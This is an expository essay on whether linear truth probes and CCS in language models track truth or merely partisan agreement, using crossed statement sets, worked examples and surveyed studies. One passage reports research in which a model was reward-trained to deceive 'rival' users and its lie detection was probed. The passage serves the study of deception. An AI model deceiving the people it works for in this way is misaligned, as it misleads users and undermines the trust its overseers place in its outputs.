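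Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, relies on users rather than professional fact-checkers. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note only if users with diverse views rate it helpful. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. They found that users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and that X had no meaningful surplus of Republicans to explain the difference, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025). Raters found 10% of the proposed notes on Republican posts helpful, compared with 7% for Democratic posts, according to Wolfson College, Oxford.

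This is the best evidence here that the imbalance in fact-checks partly reflects what people post, not just who checks the posts. It isn't conclusive, because volunteers choose which posts to write notes on. The evidence also concerns ordinary users, whereas most of the dispute over PolitiFact is about politicians.

Community Notes is also limited as an answer key because it can't certify that anything is true. Users may write a note defending a post as accurate, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing under the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. Only 3.3% of all the posts had a displayed note, and every displayed note labeled the post misleading. A missing note doesn't mean that a post is true, since most posts never get one.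 Professional fact-checkers also publish few positive verdicts. In Lee and colleagues' data, "True" and "Mostly True" made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's.

### Four statements with known answers

Given these problems, a researcher would do better to choose a few statements by hand than to use an entire archive. Two long-running disputes are enough to cover all four combinations of truth and political side.

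| Statement | Truth | More accepted on the |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. | True | Left |
| Inflation fell while Ronald Reagan was president. | True | Right |
| Inflation rose while Ronald Reagan was president. | False | Left |
| Natural patterns are the main cause of recent global warming. | False | Right |

The partisan positions on the warming statements come from the Pew survey described earlier, in which most Democrats blamed human activity and Republicans more often blamed natural patterns. The correct answer comes from the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which found that the world was about 1.06°C warmer in 2010–2019 than in 1850–1900. Its best estimate of the human contribution was 1.07°C, and it put the contribution of natural causes such as the sun and volcanoes between −0.1°C and 0.1°C.

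The right answers for the inflation statements come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index. Prices rose by 13.5% in 1980, the year before Reagan took office, and by 4.1% in 1988, his last full year. In *Beyond the Running Tally* (2002), Larry Bartels analysed a 1988 election survey that asked whether inflation had got better or worse since 1980. More than half of strong Democrats said it had got worse, while Republicans were much more likely to say it had improved.

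The left's position on warming is correct, and so is the right's position on inflation, so a probe that followed either party would get two of the four statements wrong. A set like this, in which truth and political side vary independently, is called a crossed set.

Four statements are far too few for a real test, and extending the set takes care. Under Bill Clinton, the US budget deficit fell from $255 billion in 1993 to $22 billion in 1997, but most Republicans in a 1996 survey said it had increased. This dispute would be a good addition except that "fell" would then be true and "rose" false in both economic disputes, so a probe could do well on them by detecting the verb. The 1988 poll is also old, and a model trained on recent text may not associate Reagan's inflation record with either party as strongly as it does climate change.

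### Do survey answers show what people believe?

Polls like these may overstate how far the parties differ in their beliefs. A Democrat who knows that inflation fell under Reagan might still say that it rose, to express disapproval of him. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by paying some respondents for correct answers. Even a small payment should change the answers of people who are only expressing support for their party, but not the answers of people who sincerely believe the wrong answer, because they already expect to be paid for it.

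In two experiments, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. Some people in the second experiment could also earn a smaller amount by answering "don't know", and among them the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment. People who have no idea of the answer lose nothing by guessing in their party's favour unless "don't know" also pays, so part of what looked like partisan belief was ignorance.

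*You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) also found that payments reduced partisan differences, in this case in answers about the state of the economy. But *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021) found that substantial gaps remained even when people had money at stake. So partisan answers seem to be a mixture of sincere belief, guessing and loyalty, and the proportions vary with the question.

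The mixture of sincere belief and party loyalty in people's answers doesn't matter for sorting statements by political side, because a statement that Democrats endorse out of loyalty is still one they endorse. It is a bigger problem when a crowd's answers are used to judge what is true, and it complicates the comparison between models and people. Hardly anyone who writes about politics online is paid for accuracy, so the text that models learn from probably also contains many claims made out of loyalty.

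### Statements that are neither true nor false

None of the keys can supply a label for a value judgement, but an ordinary truth probe will still give it a score between 0 and 1. That score will be near 0.5 only if the sentence's activations fall near the boundary between the true and false training statements, and nothing in the training makes this happen.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled the invented statements "neither" because a model can't have learned whether they are true. Probes fitted only on true and false statements often confidently classified the "neither" statements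 as true or false, even when given a way to abstain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that even a score of 0.5 is ambiguous. The model might be uncertain, or the probe might be bad at separating statements of that sort.

Their alternative, called sAwMIL, has three possible verdicts. It consists of three linear probes, which separate true statements from everything else, false statements from everything else, and "neither" statements from everything else. If the rescaled outputs of these probes are $z_{\text{true}}$, $z_{\text{false}}$ and $z_{\text{neither}}$, the probability of verdict $k$ is

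$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}+e^{z_{\text{neither}}}}$$

Under this method, a statement can have a low probability of being true without a high probability of being false. The method also uses every token instead of only the last one, and learns which tokens are informative. Conformal prediction then uses a separate batch of labelled statements to turn the scores into a set of plausible verdicts. A researcher can require the set to contain the right verdict at least, say, 90% of the time. A set with two verdicts indicates uncertainty.

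sAwMIL classified statements better than the two-way probes and carried over better to new topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, as a single truth direction would require. In a further test, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed the activations along each probe's direction and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending, compared with a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.16 for the simple difference of means.

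I don't think the experiment supports reading "neither" as "disputed" when this probe is run on political claims. A model's training data contains nothing about Staakess but a great deal about abortion and the minimum wage, much of it confident and contradictory. The "neither" probe might respond only to unfamiliar names, in which case it would miss disputed claims altogether. Conformal prediction doesn't help, because its guarantee holds only for statements similar to the labelled batch. Even a probe that worked would give the same label to a moral judgement and a question that divides economists.

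### Testing how stable a verdict is

Another approach is to check whether a verdict survives a change in assumptions. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) introduced such a test, P-StaT, in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They tested 21 models on the same three topics as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They then treated some of the "neither" statements as true and measured the retraction rate, which is the share of previously accepted truths that the model or probe stopped accepting.

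Dies and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In the prompting version, they put 100 "neither" statements before each question, which asked the model whether a true statement was correct. With invented cities in the prompt, the median retraction rate was just over 50%. With fictional cities it was 27%, or 17% when they used only statements that are true within the fiction. In the probing version, they relabelled the "neither" statements as true and retrained the probe. Retraction rates then stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

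The prompting version changes the model's input, and therefore its activations, while the probing version leaves the activations unchanged and changes only the researcher's classifier. So comparing the two doesn't show that models hold firm beliefs internally and waver only in what they say. A fair comparison would apply the original probe to the activations that the altered prompts produce.

The statements that models retracted were often ambiguous or obscure, and in 6 of the 21 models some involved places whose political status is disputed or unclear. Dies and colleagues leave the study of disputed claims themselves to future work.

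A successor gives each statement its own stability score. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that two beliefs can be equally strong but not equally secure. A model might be as confident that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. To measure this, they use the three-way probe to find the statements that the model accepts, and the larger set $X$ of statements that it doesn't reject. The stability of an accepted statement $P$ is

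$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of other statements } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of other statements in } X}$$

where $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the accepted statements. They estimate $\Pr(P\mid x)$ by giving the model the sentence "Given x, P" and probing its activations. If $P$ stays above the threshold for 880 out of 1,000 other statements, its stability is 0.88.

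That is also the typical value for cities across the 12 models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical value was 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. To see whether the score predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model's answer three times. The less stable statement moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic. Most of these differences were small and uncertain, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations.

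On a political claim, a low stability score could show that a confident verdict depends on what else is in the prompt. High stability would be harder to interpret. The claims in a partisan outlook support one another, so a model that had absorbed such an outlook might treat a false claim as true with high stability. Dies and colleagues note more generally that a wrong judgement that no counterevidence could change would be highly stable but unreliable.

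## Why easy statements cannot show what a probe has learned

Probes trained on a few uncontroversial topics often classify statements on a new topic correctly. This doesn't show that they detect truth, because accuracy is evidence for one explanation over another only if the two predict different scores. On easy statements, "true" and "accepted by most Democrats" predict the same scores. Adding ten thousand more statements about cities wouldn't change this, and neither would testing on an easy topic left out of the training data. Easy statements therefore can't replace a crossed set, even though one takes work to assemble.

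### Properties that coincide with truth

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the problem is inherent in the method, because a usable training set must contain only settled facts. On such a set, "accepted by the scientific community", "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable online" all coincide with truth. The same restriction keeps claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and the prediction that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050 out of any good test set, even though people would very much like to know whether a model represents such claims as true.

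Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter sensibly starts with whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves monetary policy for later. But just as a speaker who is right about the rain could be wrong about monetary policy, a probe that correctly classifies statements about cities could misclassify statements about the minimum wage.

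For political claims, it matters which partisan property a probe might have learned. Training on easy statements favours a direction for "accepted by most Democrats" exactly as much as a direction for truth, because Democrats accept that Paris is in France and reject that it is in China. It doesn't push a probe towards "accepted by more Democrats than Republicans", because the parties agree about both statements, though the probe could pick up some of the difference between the parties by accident.

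Some confounds are easy to find and remove. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier using only six surface features of the answers could often tell correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their tool removes the answer pairs whose surface features most reveal which answer is correct, and on the cleaned version the classifier does little better than chance. But pruning works only if the confound and the truth disagree in some cases, because if they agree on every statement, pruning would have to remove the whole dataset.

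### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose that a model's activation vector has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if Democrats accept the statement and −2 if they reject it. On easy statements the two always match, so every true statement sits at (1, 2) and every false one at (−1, −2). The mass-mean direction is the average true vector minus the average false one:

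$$(1,2)-(-1,-2)=(2,4)$$

A true training statement scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, a false one scores −10, and training accuracy is perfect.

The statement "Inflation fell while Ronald Reagan was president" is true, but many Democrats rejected it. Its activation is (1, −2), so its score is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6. The squeezing function turns that score into a probability of about 0.2% that the statement is true, so the probe confidently classifies a true statement as false.

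With a balanced crossed set, the training data contain equal numbers of all four combinations. The average true vector is then (1, 0), the average false one is (−1, 0), and the direction is (2, 0). The Reagan statement scores 2, or a probability of about 88%. These are the scores for the four statements in the earlier crossed set:

| Statement | Activation | Score after easy training | Score after crossed training |
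|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. (True) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Inflation fell while Ronald Reagan was president. (True) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Inflation rose while Ronald Reagan was president. (False) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Natural patterns are the main cause of recent global warming. (False) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |

After easy training, the probe gets two of the four statements right. Its AUROC for truth is 0.75, because the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs. The same scores have an AUROC of 1 against the labels "Democrats accept" and "Democrats reject". A researcher who saw only the first number might conclude that the probe tracks truth imperfectly, so it makes sense to grade a probe against both sets of labels.

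Easy training doesn't always produce this failure. If truth contributes ±*a* to the activation and acceptance contributes ±*b*, a true claim that Democrats reject scores

$$2(a^2-b^2)$$

which is negative only when *b* is larger than *a*. With acceptance at ±0.5 instead of ±2, the easily trained probe would classify all four statements correctly. (The algebra is the same as for negation, with acceptance in place of the polarity-dependent direction.) So the outcome depends on how strongly the model represents each property, and training accuracy is 100% in both cases.

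Adding a few crossed statements wouldn't fix the mass-mean probe. If a share *q* of the training statements match, split evenly between true and false, the direction becomes (2, 4(2*q* − 1)). The Reagan statement then scores 2 − 8(2*q* − 1), which is negative whenever *q* is above 62.5%. For the score to turn positive, Democrats would have to get more than 37.5% of the training statements wrong. Logistic regression could work with far fewer such statements in this noise-free example, because it keeps adjusting its weights until it fits the exceptions.

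### Would a partisan direction count as a belief?

Because accuracy is not enough, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. A direction for "accepted by most Democrats" could do well on all four if the tests use only easy statements.

A probe is accurate if its scores are mostly right on statements where the model should know the answer. A direction that tracks partisan agreement is accurate in this sense, for the reasons already given.

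Coherence means that a claim and its negation should get opposite verdicts, a paraphrase should get the same verdict as the original, and the method should also work on statements joined by "and" or "or". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the probabilities given to the two claims should add up to 1. The same test would work on disputed claims.

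A party's views can also be coherent. People who accept that human activity is the main cause of recent warming generally reject the claim that it isn't. If each Democrat's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, so does the average across all Democrats. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence alone is too weak, and they name "believed by most Westerners" as one property that would satisfy it.

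Uniformity means that the same direction, read in the same way, works across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that uniformity would justify using a probe on a subject without labels. Success on cities, numbers and plants is some reason to trust a direction on other subjects. But most Democrats also have accurate views about cities, numbers and plants, so a direction that tracked what Democrats believe would look uniform until someone tested it on a subject the party was wrong about.

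Use means that the model relies on the direction as it would on a belief when it produces text. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a researcher asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple when leaving the house in the rain. If the researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. A direction that tracks Democrats' agreement could also pass this test, since Democrats agree that umbrellas help keep people dry.

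Still, use seems the most promising of the four for separating truth from partisan agreement. A model needs correct information to do a task well, whatever any party thinks. Suppose it has to work out whether a pension that rose by 5% in 1988 kept up with prices. If it relied on what Democrats said about inflation under Reagan, it could get the wrong answer. A researcher could check whether shifting the model's activations along the candidate direction changes the calculation, although this test again needs disputed facts with known answers.

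Such tests would also be hard to interpret. With grammar, researchers know what effect to expect. Changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should make the model predict "is" instead of "are". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal, and that nobody understands the model's overall algorithm well enough to predict that effect. For example, a model writing a speech for a Democrat ought to use a representation of what Democrats accept.

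### Identical labels and opposite scores

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced a similar failure in real language models. The models played a game in which the prompt gave them a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claimed to be an ally or a rival. The model was supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed at random between trials, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which letter came next.

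On ally trials, the true value and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted to predict one is also fitted to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for the true value has an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs add up to 1 because they are computed from the same scores with the labels reversed.

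Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with rewards for playing the game well, until it gave the false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, across three training runs. But a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information needed to identify the true value.

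The labels alone didn't determine what the ally-fitted probe tracked. Two other models learned to give every rival the same value, regardless of the truth. Their ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true value on rival trials, even though the training labels were just as ambiguous.

Another of Jayabahu's results is even stronger evidence against relying on held-out accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B played the game under 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. For one variant, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on that variant's ally trials with a probe carried over unchanged from a reference prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the rival trials, the fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080, while the carried-over probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

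The mixed probe's success may partly reflect its larger training set. It had about twice as many examples as the ally-fitted probe, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may just read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But the model may not use a value that a probe can read. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

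For political claims, the equivalent of mixed training is to include disputed statements with trustworthy labels. That is possible only where the evidence settles the dispute. (Von Klinski and colleagues take a related approach to lie detectors, with test sets that separate lying from unlikely wording, a persona's beliefs and failure to follow instructions.)

### Probes fitted without labels

CCS, which looks for consistency between "Yes" and "No" answers, does not need trustworthy labels. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can perfectly satisfy CCS's consistency condition.

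The proof takes one line. Let *h* be 1 if most Democrats would answer "yes" to a question, and 0 otherwise. Now give the "Yes" version a score of *h* and the "No" version a score of 1 − *h*. The CCS loss for that question is

$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

which is as low as it can go. Nothing in the calculation depends on what *h* stands for. It could be the truth, a Republican's answer or the result of a coin toss.

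A further theorem starts from any probe at all. For each question where someone wants a different answer, replace both scores with 1 minus their old values. The new probe gives whatever answers that person chose, and its loss is the same as before. (This holds for a corrected version of the loss, which treats high and low scores alike.)

These theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. In practice, the result depends on which properties stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test which ones CCS finds.

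In one experiment, researchers asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes had instead learned to perfectly distinguish prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

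A more realistic version introduced a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Alice's stated opinion of the review, positive or negative, was chosen at random in each prompt. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. An instruction-tuned version of another model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

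This result doesn't prove that the probes detected an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get it by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the proposed answer.

Their experiment closest to politics avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she explained by saying she doesn't like capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer. Those probes did fairly well on other topics, so they hadn't just failed at the task. Two other unsupervised methods were mostly accurate even on companies.

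The team also tried statements that implied a political stance linked to mistaken beliefs. The resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, and the team couldn't show that the probes tracked anyone's beliefs.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. This makes sense because a word or opinion added at random matches the correct label half the time. The researchers had in effect built a crossed set, so training on the labels could separate truth from the added word or opinion.

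### Removing a distracting property

CCS can detect "Banana" even though the word appears in both versions of each question and CCS looks for something that differs between them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models also represent combinations of properties, such as whether the prompt contains "Banana" together with the answer "positive". Such a combination differs between the two versions. Subtracting one average from the whole dataset can't remove it, because the combination points one way for prompts with "Banana" and the other way for prompts with "Shed".

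Their solution, cluster normalisation, begins by averaging the two vectors in each pair. This preserves the effect of the random word but largely cancels the effects of the opposite answers. An algorithm then groups similar averages, which should put the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. Subtracting a separate average within each group removes the distracting combination.

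Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, another open model. The method raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words in the prompts, and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's stated opinion. Alice's opinion misled ordinary CCS less than it had in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. They couldn't reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried, because ordinary CCS was already accurate there. The anti-capitalist experiment, which most resembles a political dispute, therefore has the weakest support.

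Cluster normalisation would probably not remove partisan agreement. It preserves truth because truth changes between the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, and so cancels out in the average. Democrats' agreement also changes between the two versions, since if they accept "Yes" they reject "No", so the method would preserve that too.

Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates. On a set of common claims, cluster-normalised CCS had an accuracy of 0.65 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. Accuracy was almost the same without cluster normalisation.

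### How many truth-like directions are there?

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, accepted that the method might find something other than a model's own beliefs, but he expected few alternatives. He argued that it is useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a typical person would call it true, but of little use to represent what Bill Gates thinks of every statement unless the prompt calls for it. A researcher could therefore list the few truth-like features and would need only a little more information to pick the right one.

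Burns also suggested telling the two features apart by using questions so hard that people have no idea of the answer. On these questions, a feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be near 0% or 100% if the model knows the answer.

That idea could help with partisan agreement too. Few Democrats know the atomic number of hafnium, so a direction for what most Democrats accept shouldn't separate true statements about it from false ones. In the two-number example, a little-known truth might sit at (1, 0) and a little-known falsehood at (−1, 0). Training on such statements would give the direction (2, 0), the same one a crossed set gives. Testing on them would be less useful, because the misleading direction (2, 4) also classifies them correctly. Little-known facts also wouldn't separate truth from what experts or reference works accept,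 and the method works only if the model knows them.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the candidates will be few. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. All of these could be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

A simple example shows how large the number of possible directions could get. Suppose a model gives each of three disputed claims its own axis, with the claim at 1 and its denial at −1. Any direction whose three coordinates are each 1 or −1 then gives each claim and its denial opposite scores. There are 2³ = 8 such directions, one for every way of accepting or rejecting the three claims. With 20 claims there are more than a million. Real models probably don't keep claims so separate, but a direction could still track partisan agreement if a model grouped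 together the claims that one party accepts.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, looked for additional directions by fitting a CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. For an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% at the first step. Roger concluded that there were at least 20 good candidates for the model's beliefs.

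Untrained random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, so the high accuracy is less impressive than it seems. They did this well partly because researchers using CCS choose whether a high score means true or false after seeing which choice gives better accuracy.

Burns replied that 20 directions needn't be 20 different features. If the true and false statements form two groups that are far apart, many different boundaries will separate them. For example, if every true statement has an activation of 1 in each of 20 positions and every false one has −1 in each, any single position classifies every statement perfectly. The 20 axes are at right angles to each other, but they all classify the statements the same way.

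Burns found support for this in another of Roger's results. When Roger removed the single direction between the average true and average false activations, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this to suggest that there was only one truth-like feature.

That doesn't follow, because truth and partisan acceptance are separate properties in the two-number example, yet they are erased together on easy statements. Every easy statement has an activation of either (1, 2) or (−1, −2), and removing the direction between those points moves both to (0, 0). The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and both classify the easy statements perfectly, but they classify the Reagan statement in opposite ways.

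Burns is right that the count of 20 doesn't show how many different features there are. He also said that what matters is whether the directions sort statements in the same way. Datasets on which all the directions do well can't show this, so the next step would be to compare how they sort a crossed set of disputed claims.

### A test on political statements

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes on real political claims, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The claims came from LIAR, a large but messy crossed set of PolitiFact statements in which the labels for factual correctness and political stance are uncorrelated.

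The methods they tested included CCS and a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. With a prompt about political stance, every method's output matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels, as it should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's output still matched the stance labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles, which combine many directions into one score.

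The number-comparison probe's training data contained only easy arithmetic facts with correct labels, but its scores on political statements followed political leaning more closely than truth.

Canavan and colleagues think the methods pick up whatever stands out most to the model, and other tests in the paper fit this. They gave the model correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They also tried cluster normalisation in some experiments, and it didn't change their conclusions.

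The methods were also overconfident about value judgements. Canavan and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of the model on a mix of maths solutions and liberal and conservative opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should score the maths solutions near the extremes and the opinions near the middle. The researchers measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the maths. A result of 50% would mean that the opinions were spread as widely as the maths. None of the methods that were unsupervised or trained on easy data reached 60%, although some were good at telling correct maths from incorrect.

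The LIAR result doesn't show that party overrides facts the model has learned. A model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned the facts behind many PolitiFact claims, but the wording often reveals which side the speaker is on. If the activations contain little information about truth and a lot about politics, a probe's scores will mostly reflect politics, even if truth would outweigh politics on a claim whose answer the model had learned. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the test on political claims whose answers the model has clearly learned.

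## How training text could tie truth to political alignment

Canavan and colleagues found that a probe trained on number comparisons tracked political leaning when applied to real political claims. One possible reason is that the model links truth with politics. Pretraining uses no truth labels, so any such link would have to form because it helps the model predict text. Researchers have proposed two ways a truth direction could form for this reason, and either could also link that direction to politics.

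### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can lower its prediction error by giving "flat" a higher probability.

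To look for this pattern in real text, they used event labels from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Of the 71,274 events labeled as certain, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two events from the same document would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time (0.0209 squared). The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between documents than expected by chance.

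These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *MAVEN* that they are Wikipedia articles. A bigger problem is that the "certain-false" label marks events that the text says did not happen, not false statements. The annotators judged each event from the text alone, so an accurate sentence such as "The army did not attack the town" would count as containing a certain-false event. The figures therefore show that denials cluster in the same documents, not that falsehoods do. The hypothesis is still plausible, since conspiracy sites exist, but this count doesn't test it.

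### A toy model of truth encoding

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether co-occurrence is enough to create a truth direction. They trained tiny transformers on sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. The true and false sequences don't differ in style or source.

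A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge on the last word. A model that checks the first pair can be confident after a correct one and spread its bets after a wrong one. When there are very many possible attributes, checking lowers the average prediction error by

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is a full bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

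The simplest version of the model checks the first pair by cancellation. It first memorises which attribute belongs to which subject. Attention then adds up what the first subject and attribute contribute. For the false pair "France, Rome", the sum contains

$$-\alpha_1\,\text{France}+\alpha_2\,\text{Italy}+\beta_1\,\text{Paris}-\beta_2\,\text{Rome}$$

where each name stands for a vector and the coefficients are positive. "France" contributes its stored answer, Paris, and "Rome" contributes the country it really belongs to, Italy. For the true pair "France, Paris", the four terms become

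$$-\alpha_1\,\text{France}+\alpha_2\,\text{France}+\beta_1\,\text{Paris}-\beta_2\,\text{Paris}$$

and largely cancel. A true pair therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false pair. The model next rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever remains after a true pair, including the prediction for the last word. The rescaling makes the model more confident after a true pair, and it also lets a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones.

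In models that learned all their parameters from data in which 99% of sequences were true, memorisation took about 1,000 batches of training examples. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At around the same time, the models became less confident in their memorised answers when the first pair was false. Small transformers trained on English sentences about real facts went through the same two phases.

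Large pretrained models show part of this pattern. Llama 3 8B assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false statements than after two true ones, and pushing its activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability. Pythia-6.9B is an open model with copies saved throughout its training. The AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.38 at the start of training to 0.83 at the end. But the truth signal grew while the model was still memorising facts, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling created it. Real models respond to false context as the hypothesis predicts, but probably through a different or more complicated mechanism.

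Politics could influence what the model learns as true. In the toy model, the "correct" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data, so for a disputed claim, the model might store whichever version appears there more often.

Neighbouring claims tend to share a political side, so training also rewards a model for tracking that side. A conservative page might contain both the true claim that inflation fell under Reagan and the false claim that natural patterns are the main cause of recent warming. Tracking the page's political side would help the model predict the second claim, whereas tracking the truth of the first would make the second harder to predict.

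### The truthful-persona hypothesis

The other proposal starts from groups of writers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, note that no single source is right about everything. To connect sources that are accurate on different topics, a model needs features those sources share, such as a formal style or agreement with certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call this shared profile a truthful persona. A model that detects this persona in a passage can continue the passage accurately, even on a topic it has never seen that writer discuss.

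They define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field accept, so strictly speaking the hypothesis is about expert consensus. Their examples of truthful sources include the BBC, the *New York Times* and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while their examples of untruthful ones include InfoWars, a far-right conspiracy site. Political language could easily be one of the features that separate such groups.

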